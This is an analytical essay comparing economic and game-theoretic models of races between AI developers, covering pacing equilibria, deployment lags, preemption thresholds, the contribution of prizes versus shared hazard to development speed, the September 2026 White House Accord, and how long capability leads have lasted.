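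But faster safety research may not be enough to change what the firms do. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing becomes an equilibrium when g reaches 0.7, and racing remains one until g passes 0.85. Between these speeds, two firms that expect each other to race will keep racing, although both would prefer to pace.

Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during the race, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers that come later. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

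### Hidden capabilities

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a company may use a new model internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. A firm sees its rival's capability only at deployment, and both profits and danger depend on deployed models.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices after a delay of L and then races too. By then the first firm has built a lead of (1 − g)L, and its rival can't close the gap because both are now at full speed.

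With a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of this deviation follows from the example's numbers. While the rival is still pacing, the racing firm's profit grows at α − βg = 1.5 instead of 1. If the rival never noticed, racing would be worth 1/(3 − 1.5 + 0.9) = 0.417. With a lag of L, the value is

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

| Lag before the rival notices | Value of secretly racing | Value of pacing |
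|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing therefore lasts only if internal models become visible within about 0.61 units of time. With a lag that long, a firm can gain a permanent lead of about 0.3, which keeps its profit 36% higher than if its rival had kept up.

The longest tolerable lag rises steeply with the hazard, from 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 to 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.87 at 0.95. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing holds however long the lag, because racing isn't worthwhile even if the rival never notices. Transparency therefore matters most when the hazard is barely high enough for the firms to prefer pacing.

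These lags are in the model's units of time, not years. If one unit were a year, the discount rate of 3 would mean that a firm valued a dollar next year at 5 cents today. If the firm instead discounts at 30% a year, one unit is ten years, the hazard of 0.9 becomes 9% a year, and the longest tolerable lag is about six years. At a hazard of 6% a year, the longest tolerable lag is about ten months. With these numbers, a few months of secrecy would undermine pacing only if the hazard were close to the lower cutoff.

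Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest having outside evaluators work inside the company, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. Observers outside the company would struggle to do the same job because, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

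In Armstrong and colleagues' one-time race, teams were safest when they knew nothing about capabilities. Information helps here because a firm can respond to it, but it only makes pacing possible. If two firms start level and there is any positive lag, both racing is a Nash equilibrium at every level of danger, because neither firm can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

### If stopping is permanent

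A firm that slows down in this model can speed up again whenever it likes. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm instead develops at full speed until it stops for good, after which it keeps the profits from what it has already built. Development itself is dangerous from the start, and the danger disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes capability only up to a ceiling. At that ceiling, a firm would stop if its rival had stopped, even though it could pull ahead, so each knows that the other will follow if it stops. In one example with a steadily growing hazard, a firm without a rival would stop at a capability of 1.9, while two rivals would stop at 3.5 or earlier.

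A delay in noticing that a rival has stopped can remove this ceiling. Suppose α, β and r are as before and the hazard of development is constant at 2.5. At the moment of decision, stopping together is worth 1/3 (about 0.333) to each firm and racing forever is worth 0.222. A firm that stops alone loses profit to its rival and remains in danger until the rival notices. If noticing takes 0.1 units of time on average, stopping alone is worth 0.263, so endless racing isn't an equilibrium. If it takes 1 unit, stopping alone is worth only 0.178, and two firms that expect each other to race will race until a disaster occurs. Endless racing becomes an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 0.25.

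Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. In this model, rivals who all feel that way may still wait for each other to stop. Even when firms notice each other's moves quickly enough that endless racing is unsustainable, each would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under a further condition on profits and danger, this waiting carries the technology past the ceiling by at most an amount on the order of the average delay.

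In the model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever. If it is weak, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. When suspicion is moderate, faster detection can at first make firms lose so little by waiting for proof that a rival has stopped that neither stops first. When detection becomes faster still, a firm that stops can count on its rival following soon, and immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again.

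Stopping permanently also requires a higher hazard to justify than pacing does. With α = 2 and a constant hazard, a firm whose rival has already stopped will stop only if the hazard is at least 2, because it gives up all its future growth. Firms that can follow a rising safety threshold give up only part of their growth, and in the earlier example they prefer pacing at any hazard above 0.5.

### Why the answer differs from Tan's

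Tan's game ends with the first deployment, so a player that waits may lose the whole prize before it can react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can catch up if the frontrunner slows down. Racing ahead brings only a temporary advantage if the rival can see it and respond. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so even a firm that is far ahead has a reason to avoid one.

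What matters most is whether firms can respond to each other's speed. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose their balance of speed and safety only once. Even so, according to the University of Chicago's account, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can achieve something similar without a binding commitment, because each can see whether the other is keeping to the slower pace.

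Part of Tan's argument still holds. If a firm is sure that a rival level with it will race, its best response is to race too, so racing remains an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9.

Tan's model varies how bad a catastrophe would be, while Fudenberg and Koh's varies how likely it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their future profits, whether the disaster bankrupts an industry or kills everyone. At a constant hazard of 0.3 in their main example, racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.400. If a disaster also imposed a separate loss on each firm, racing would bring an expected discounted loss of about 9% of that amount, while pacing at the threshold would bring none. A separate loss of about 0.38, roughly what the whole firm is worth, would therefore make pacing as good as racing. Executives who fear for their own lives may count such a loss, but a firm that cares only about profit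 doesn't, and neither counts most of the harm to everyone else. The firms may therefore race when society would be better off if they paced.

The model also has only two firms. If there were a third, it might overtake both while the frontrunner waited for the laggard. Safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can't speed it up by doing extra safety research during a pause or by sharing what they learn. If they could, g would rise while they paced, and they would lose less by holding back.

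Finally, both firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is and how quickly the danger grows above it. Real developers may disagree about both. If one firm put the threshold higher than its rival did, it could go past the rival's estimate while sincerely trying to pace. Under a grim trigger, the rival would respond by racing.

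## Whether the rival would deploy anyway

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down and see what their rival does, but Tan's players can't, because the first deployment ends the game. Tan shows that such a player does better to lead than to follow, however severe a catastrophe would be. But a player that holds back becomes the follower only if its rival deploys. If the rival holds back too, there is no catastrophe to share. Tan doesn't compare leading with joint waiting when he derives the preemption threshold, but his payoffs are enough to do so.

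### How likely the rival must be to deploy

In the example used so far for Tan's model, an AGI worth V = 100 has a probability π = 0.8 of being aligned. Each player loses D = 500 in a catastrophe, and the leader invests I = 10 and receives all of V. The expected payoff is −30 for the leader and −100 for the follower. If neither player ever deploys, each gets 0.

Suppose a player decides once whether to deploy, and would be first if it did. Deploying is worth −30 to it. Waiting is worth −100 if its rival then deploys and 0 if the rival doesn't. If the rival would deploy with probability q, waiting is worth −100q on average, so deploying is better only if −30 > −100q, or q > 0.30. A player should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is 20%, and deploy if it thinks the chance is 40%.

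In symbols, deploying is better if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > −q(1 − π)D,

and therefore if

q > 1 − (πV − I)/((1 − π)D).

This holds inside the suicide region, where leading beats following but has a negative expected payoff. The table gives the value that q must exceed.

| Value of AGI, V | D = 500 | D = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 137.5 | 0 | 0.90 |

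The size of the catastrophe, D, therefore matters when a player chooses between deploying and joint waiting, because the danger exists only if the player deploys. D cancels out when comparing leading with following, because the player faces the same danger either way.

At V = 100, a player needs to be at least 70% confident that its rival will hold back for waiting to be rational if D is 500, but only 7% confident if D is 5,000. The required confidence is inversely proportional to D, just as it is inversely proportional to the cost of acceleration in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues. A player that thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back should deploy if D is below 700 and wait if it is above.

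These figures assume that a player that deploys is certain to be first and that joint waiting is worth zero. If both players might deploy at the same moment and a coin toss decided who led, deploying would be less attractive, and the threshold at V = 100 and D = 500 would rise from 0.30 to 0.46. If instead the players valued a world without AGI at 50, the threshold would be 0.53. If they expected to lose 30 or more in such a world, perhaps because they were in decline, they would deploy even if they were sure that their rival wouldn't.

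In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh derive a similar threshold for a firm that suspects its rival might never stop developing. In one of their examples, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard of disaster is 1. If a firm takes one unit of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped, their formulas imply that stopping first is worthwhile when there is at least an 11% chance that the rival would stop in response. With immediate detection, the threshold is 4.7%, or 1.2% if the hazard is also doubled. These thresholds are low because endless racing is certain to end in disaster. But if noticing takes more than 15 units on average, stopping first isn't worthwhile even if the rival would certainly stop in response.

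The rival's timing matters as well as its intentions. In Tan's model, safety improves while the players wait, so a rival that deploys later is less dangerous. Suppose a player is certain that its rival will deploy, and safety research progresses at Tan's rate λ = 0.2 per year. If the rival will deploy in six years, its system will have a 94% chance of being aligned, and following will be worth −30, the same as leading now. With D at 5,000, a delay of just over four months is enough to make the two equal. But a player that knew the date could wait and then deploy just before its rival, and the rival could make the same plan.

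### How waiting can unravel

Tan's conclusion holds much more generally if both players know that deployment will eventually be worthwhile on its own. Suppose π stays at 0.8 and V is certain to rise past the break-even threshold of 137.5. From that point, a player does better by deploying than by waiting forever, so the players can't both wait indefinitely.

| Value of AGI, V | Leading | Following | Advantage of leading |
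|---|---|---|---|
| 137.5 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| 130 | −6 | −100 | 94 |
| 100 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 50 | −70 | −100 | 30 |
| 12.5 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

If one player plans to deploy as soon as V reaches 137.5, the other would be left with −100 as the follower. It does better to deploy slightly earlier, at 137, and lose only 0.4. The first player foresees this and would rather deploy at 136 and lose 1.2 than become the follower. Each can keep planning to deploy before the other until V is 12.5, the preemption threshold, where leading is no better than following. One player deploys there, and both have an expected payoff of −100.

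The reasoning is the same as in Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption race, but here the players lose heavily instead of merely giving up a profit. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad wouldn't delay deployment. With D at 5,000, deployment doesn't pay on its own until V reaches 1,262.5, but following is worth −1,000 and the undercutting still ends at V = 12.5. If V doubled every year, it would take about 3.5 years to rise from 12.5 to the original threshold of 137.5, and 6.7 years to reach 1,262.5. The worse catastrophe would therefore postpone only the date at which deployment pays on its own, by about three years.

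*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2015) gives a general procedure for determining when preemption is unavoidable. Preemption is unavoidable only when leading now is worth more than anything the players could get by continuing, so an advantage to moving first is not enough on its own. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) uses the same criterion for two firms deciding when to invest.

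Steg's procedure starts with the most that the players could hope to get by waiting, and finds the first date at which leading is worth more. Preemption must happen by then, which can lower the value of waiting, so the next round may find an earlier date. The rounds continue until the date stops changing. With Tan's payoffs, the players can at first hope for 0 by waiting forever, and leading is worth more than 0 once V passes 137.5. Since one of them will deploy by then, the most that both can expect from waiting is −100. Leading is worth more than −100 at any V above 12.5, so the second round reaches the preemption threshold. The procedure applies to equilibria in which both players have the same expected payoff. It also assumes that moving at the same time is the worst outcome for both, but Tan doesn't say what happens if both deploy at once.

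V may never reach the break-even threshold. Tan assumes that it moves randomly, with no upper limit. If V has no upward or downward trend and we ignore discounting, the chance that it ever climbs from 100 to 137.5 is 100/137.5, or 73%. From 50, the chance is 36%.

If both players planned to wait until V reached 137.5, a player at V = 50 would face a 36% chance of losing 100, so waiting would be worth −36, compared with −70 for leading. But once V passed 72, leading would be better than waiting. Each player would therefore expect its rival to deploy at 72, which would make leading better from about 50. Expecting the rival to deploy at 50 would then lower the threshold to about 39. After ten rounds of this reasoning the threshold is about 19, and it gradually approaches 12.5.

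So joint waiting still breaks down under uncertainty if the players reason perfectly, but this result is more fragile. A player only has to see that its rival will deploy by a known date when V is certain to rise, but when V moves randomly, the player must also trust its rival to follow a long chain of reasoning about what each expects the other to expect.

### When waiting can last

The argument starts from a date, or at least a possible date, at which deployment pays on its own. Suppose there is no such date because V can never exceed 200 and π stays at 0.8. The most that leading can be worth is then

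160 − 10 − 0.2D = 150 − 0.2D,

which is negative if D is above 750. With D at 1,000, a player that leads loses at least 50. If it expects its rival never to deploy, it does better to wait and get 0. The rival is in the same position, so waiting forever is an equilibrium.

Preemption at V = 12.5 is still an equilibrium too. A player that expects its rival to deploy at the next moment prefers to lead, however large D is. The cost of a catastrophe therefore doesn't change the value at which preemption begins, but it can determine whether the players are able to avoid preemption. In general, permanent waiting is possible if

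D > (πV_max − I)/(1 − π),

where V_max is the highest value AGI could ever have. At π = 0.8, a catastrophe must be roughly four times as bad as the greatest possible prize is good.

Tan's description of AGI leaves open whether the condition holds. He calls the cost of ruin potentially unbounded, which would seem to favour restraint, but he also expects the value of AGI to grow faster than exponentially because it would replace human mental work at no marginal cost. A government that would not accept a one-in-five chance of human extinction for any prize meets the condition, but one that expects AGI to bring unlimited power may not.

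Progress in safety creates a further difficulty, because it can also make deployment worthwhile eventually. If V stays at 100 and D at 500, leading breaks even when π reaches 0.85, which takes only about 17 months from 0.8 at Tan's rate of learning. With D at 5,000, π must reach 0.98, which takes about 12 years from 0.8. Under Tan's formula, π eventually gets arbitrarily close to 1, so deployment becomes worthwhile at some date for any finite D.

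The players can then undercut each other at ever lower levels of safety. A player left behind when π is 0.85 gets −75, so it would rather lead from π = 0.725 onwards. Its rival can anticipate that and lead from 0.62. The undercutting ends at π = 0.1, where the expected prize only just covers the investment and each player gets −450. In practice it would stop sooner, when one player first had a system it could deploy.

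In Tan's model, then, waiting can last forever only if there are limits on how safe and how valuable AGI can become. If π could never exceed 0.95 and V could never exceed 200, D would have to be above 3,600. Otherwise, the prospect of a safe AGI makes it irrational to wait for one, unless the players can respond to each other or commit to waiting.

### A model of release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, March 2026) models a race between two firms that each choose when to release an AI system, with safety improving while they wait. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as "preliminary and incomplete".

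A system's quality rises with development time at a diminishing rate, and higher-quality systems do less harm. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market and the second gets 1 − α. A firm's profit is its market share times the quality of its system at release, discounted at rate r. In the main example, α is 0.7, r is 0.1 and quality at time t is 1 − e^(−t).

A firm with no rival would release at t = 2.40, when further improvement is no longer worth the delay. With two firms, the payoffs are as follows.

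| What happens | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both release at 2.40 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| One releases just before 2.40, the other at 2.40 | 0.501 | 0.215 |
| One releases at 0.38, the other at 2.40 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Both release at 0.38 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

Waiting together until t = 2.40 can't last, because either firm could raise its profit from 0.358 to 0.501 by releasing a moment earlier. The firms keep undercutting each other until the planned release date falls to t = 0.38, where leading and following are both worth 0.215.

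Qi calculates this date correctly but then claims that both firms release on it, which doesn't fit Qi's own payoffs. If both release at 0.38, each gets 0.153, and either could get 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. The equilibrium is for one firm to release at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Qi's proof mentions that firms might randomise to deal with simultaneous release, but the later calculations have both releasing at 0.38.

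*Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) explains that an equilibrium in which both players wait until the preemption date requires one to be sure of becoming the leader and the other to be sure that they won't move at the same time.

The mistake affects Qi's other conclusions. Qi predicts that competing firms will release their systems almost simultaneously, and cites four major releases in November 2025 as a striking confirmation. In the corrected equilibrium, the second firm takes about six times as long as the first to develop its system, so if the November releases are relevant to the model, they are evidence against it. Qi also puts social welfare under competition at −0.59, but if only one of the two systems comes out early, Qi's welfare formula gives about 0.06, slightly better than no release at all.

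Even with the right equilibrium, Qi's model can't be used to test Tan's cancellation. In Tan's model, the players bear the harm themselves, but it makes no difference to whether they would rather lead or follow. In Qi's model, the harm falls on society and doesn't enter either firm's profit, so the firms ignore it. Every release in Qi's model is also profitable, so neither firm has any reason to wait forever.

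### Whether the race is already under way

Deploying at an expected loss is rational only under fairly strict conditions. The win must be irreversible, since a player that could later recover its position would lose less by letting its rival go first. The player must also have no chance to respond before the rival has won. If it does have one, threats such as the grim trigger may sustain restraint, provided that each player notices soon enough when the other stops holding back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model with a deployment lag.

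Even when a win is irreversible and comes without warning, deploying early is rational only if the player has reason to think that waiting will fail. It may believe that its rival is likely enough to deploy, or it may expect that deployment will later become worthwhile in itself.

Tan's defence is that the race has already begun, so the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This amounts to setting q at 1. If that is right, a player above the preemption threshold should lead at any finite D. But if q is 0.99, a player at V = 100 should wait once D exceeds 35,000.

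However, accelerating development is different from deploying at an expected loss. A state may build quickly to be ready if its rival deploys, or because it expects its system to be safe by the time it is finished. If the rival has the same payoffs, it too should deploy only if it expects to be preempted or foresees a date when deployment will bring an expected gain. Without such a date, Tan's default describes one of two equilibria, and we can't tell from the payoffs which one the players are in.

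Developers' statements fit a lack of trust better than a wish to race. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin* that after Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2026 about a pause that every competitor would join, Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause the development or deployment of new models when its safety measures fell behind. Qi reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. These statements suggest that people who run AI companies believe q is high. But the statements concern the development and release of today's models, and a company might judge a rival's willingness to risk a catastrophe quite differently.

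Tan himself accepts that the rival's expected behaviour matters. He writes that if reliable monitoring showed a rival would be technically unable to deploy for a long time, the other player could ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. In effect, q would be zero during that time.

He also warns that monitoring could cause a final sprint, in which the trailing player sees that its rival is about to deploy and rushes out an unsafe system in self-defence. His formula for unequal safety levels implies this is less likely than he suggests, because the player with the less safe system may do better to let its rival deploy first.

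Suppose the frontrunner's system has a 0.8 chance of being aligned. At V = 100 and D = 500, the laggard gains by rushing only if its own system's chance is above 0.68. At D = 5,000, that threshold rises to 0.79, almost as high as the frontrunner's chance. A worse catastrophe therefore deters a laggard whose system is clearly less safe, even if the laggard is certain that its rival will deploy. The deterrent weakens if the laggard also fears living under the winner. If living under a winner with an aligned AGI would lower its payoff by 50, the threshold at D = 500 falls to 0.62.

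## How much the prize for coming first speeds development

A developer that fears living under the winner has more reason to hurry. But developers might hurry even if coming first brought no prize, because each ignores most of the harm its speed could do to the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to work out how much of their haste comes from the prize.

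### A contest over arrival dates

Gan models a takeoff period, which begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends a fixed 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower lab knows more about safety at each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, and a capable model is dangerous for as long as it is in use.

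Every lab that survives the takeoff keeps a value B, and one of them also wins a prize. In the main scenario, three labs compete for a prize worth 3B, so the winner ends up with 4B and each loser with B. A catastrophe caused by any lab leaves all three with nothing. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time.

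These labs go faster than they would if they chose a pace together, for two reasons. First, each lab gains by arriving a month before the others, even though nobody's odds of coming first would change if every lab arrived a month earlier. Second, a lab that speeds up puts all three labs' stakes at risk but considers only its own.

### Separating the two forces

Let M be the amount by which the total hazard of the takeoff falls if all the labs take one month longer. In the main scenario, M rises with the share of computing power that labs spend on research, so a month of delay reduces the hazard more when the labs are moving faster.

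Suppose the three labs are level and one of them speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. The total hazard rises by M/3, because only one of the three systems arrives sooner. In return, the lab receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year. Its chance of winning also rises by 1.67 percentage points. Since the prize is 3B and the lab's expected stake is 2B, the better odds are worth 0.0167 × 3B/2B = 2.5% of the stake. The lab gains by speeding up until

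M/3 = 0.25% + 2.5%, so M = 8.25%.

A common rule that sets one research share for all three labs changes their arrival dates together. The hazard then changes by the full M and nobody's odds change, so the labs do best where M = 0.25%. In general, N racing labs stop speeding up at

M = Nr + κ(N − 1)w,

where r is the monthly discount rate and w is the prize's share of the industry's total value, one half in this case. Under a common rule, they stop at M = r.

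Gan can remove one force at a time. If speed doesn't affect who wins, κ is zero and racing labs stop at M = 0.75%. If each lab considers all the harm but still competes for the prize, it stops at M = 2.75%. The 37 months in the table come from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work | M where labs stop | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
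|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted harm only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the harm, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

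The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. If labs counted all the harm, the contest would add 2.5 points to the level of M at which they stop. Because each lab counts only a third of the harm, the contest adds 7.5 points instead. Removing either force eliminates the extra 5 points. The 91% figure therefore measures only how much a policy would achieve if it ended the contest and changed nothing else.

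### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and treats them as a scenario rather than as estimates. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets κ to produce that share. Gan therefore attributes to the contest only the part of the assumed speed that discounting and uncounted harm can't explain.

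This makes the result sensitive to the level of danger. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, a month of delay is worth only about 1.7% at the same research share. Discounting and uncounted harm account for 0.75%, leaving less than one percentage point for the contest. The contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, and the gap shrinks to the difference between 25% and 3.8%. The κ that fits this case is about 0.01, which means a one-year lead would multiply a lab's odds by 1.12 instead of 2.5. The market is the same in both cases, and the contest looks weaker only because Gan holds the labs' speed fixed while making delay less valuable.

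Below a risk of about 11.8%, the calibration fails because discounting and uncounted harm alone would push the labs past the assumed 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, and reasonably argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. But if lab leaders believe the risk is 10%, the model can explain their haste without any prize.

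No value of κ fits a takeoff shorter than about 13 months either, because the same danger falls within fewer months and a lab that hurries avoids more of it by spending less time at each level. Yet the median forecasts for this period from the AI Futures Project's own model range from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, labs in a takeoff of 9 or 12 months spend 95% of their computing power on research, the most the model allows. The calibration also fails if a 12-month pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from using capable models rather than training new ones.

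The common rule's 69 months are even harder to take literally. Computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so it would grow about 2,900-fold over that time. The labs would have to keep buying chips at this pace for nearly six years while using almost none of them for research. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months, which is probably a better guide to what a real agreement might achieve. Under this rule, labs spend 7.7% on research, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the risk is 47%.

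### More competitors

In Gan's model, adding a lab makes every lab race harder, because each one counts a smaller part of the harm and has one more rival to take the prize from. Going from two labs to four raises the share of computing power each devotes to research from 11% to the maximum of 95%, and the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may devote less computing power to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

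In Gan's model, new labs bring their own computing power, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model share a fixed pool of resources. Fragmentation increases the danger in both models, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on where a new firm's resources come from.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical market size, beyond which firms race at an expected loss. So cutting firms' resources does not always make them safer. UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, explains that extra resources are most likely to help when there are few firms, because those firms can then increase both safety and speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

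### When one lab slows down alone

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06% and the other two are free to respond, those two slow down by cutting their shares from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

A lab that slows down alone arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Gan's formulas imply that its expected payoff drops from 0.48B to 0.38B, even though a catastrophe has become less likely. If all three labs kept to the rule, each would get about 1.59B, but a lab that raced at 50% while the others kept to it would get about 2.24B. The choice between these two speeds is a prisoner's dilemma, so Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail.

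If one of the three labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is worth more than 3B, but speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario the prize is worth exactly 3B, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one firm's commitment to caution would spread to others.

The labs in Gan's model also choose their research shares only once. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can't offer to slow down for a month and see what happens. The failure of a pledge in Gan's model therefore doesn't show that restraint would fail among labs that watch each other closely.

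### If every lab published its findings

Publication could remove both forces. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each lab's research would also change the arrival date for everyone. With three labs, each would weigh a third of the industry's extra hazard against a third of the time saved, which is the same balance as under the common rule. Gan proves that the labs would slow to that rule's pace without any agreement about speed.

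Real publication is less complete. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings too. It treats the danger as misalignment, so it doesn't count the harm people might do with capabilities that anyone can copy. Every lab also has to take part, because one that kept its findings secret while reading everyone else's could get ahead. Immediate publication therefore needs some of the same trust or enforcement as a common rule.

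### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

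The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's commitments. Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. It will also work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. The companies will meet to set safety standards, and the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

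None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord therefore leaves the race unchanged, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could make labs put more effort into safety, but the labs would then race faster. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would raise the share used for research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same share for safety.

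An audit might still slow a company down, because the signatories promise to fix the problems that their controls and auditors find, and keeping that promise might mean holding back a model for months. Gan's analysis doesn't cover this possibility, since it doesn't include monitoring or oversight. The accord does less to help rivals slow down together. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on firms seeing each other's progress, but under the accord auditors report to each company's own board, and no one has to publish the reports.

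### Whether AGI is winner-takes-all

Gan's results depend heavily on κ, the strength of the contest. If κ were half as large, racing labs would spend 8% on research and run a 49% risk. If it were twice as large, they would spend 95% and run an 81% risk. But the assumed speed determines only the product of κ and w, the prize's share of the industry's value. A huge prize that depends loosely on who arrives first would fit as well as a smaller one that depends on it strictly. We have to look at AGI itself to learn how much the winner takes.

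In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for a winner-takes-all race before criticising it. The argument is that large numbers of AGI systems working together could replace most human labour and greatly speed up science and technology. Economic and technological superiority would then become military superiority. Its owner could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to achieve "complete world domination". The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner reportedly persuaded some people in Washington with a similar argument, in which the survival of the free world depends on winning.

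Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an AI far more capable than today's may be only slightly more capable than a close competitor's. If capability advances through many levels, a state with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15 AI but not one with level 29 AI. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics could keep even a very capable AI from manufacturing them quickly.

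A long lead may be hard to build. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it. A laggard can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, or steal the better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies were generally believed in 2025 to be at level 2 or 3 on a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Rivals might also sabotage a frontrunner before it gets too far ahead.

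Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the effect on incentives with a small game. In the version that favours racing, a state gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They then lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

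That is true only in the strict sense, because with these numbers racing still never does worse than holding back. Racing yields the same 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. Doubts about the prize alone therefore don't make restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the payoff from mutual restraint to 4, a state should hold back whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do so.

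### How long leads last

Recent leads have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single measure of models' abilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

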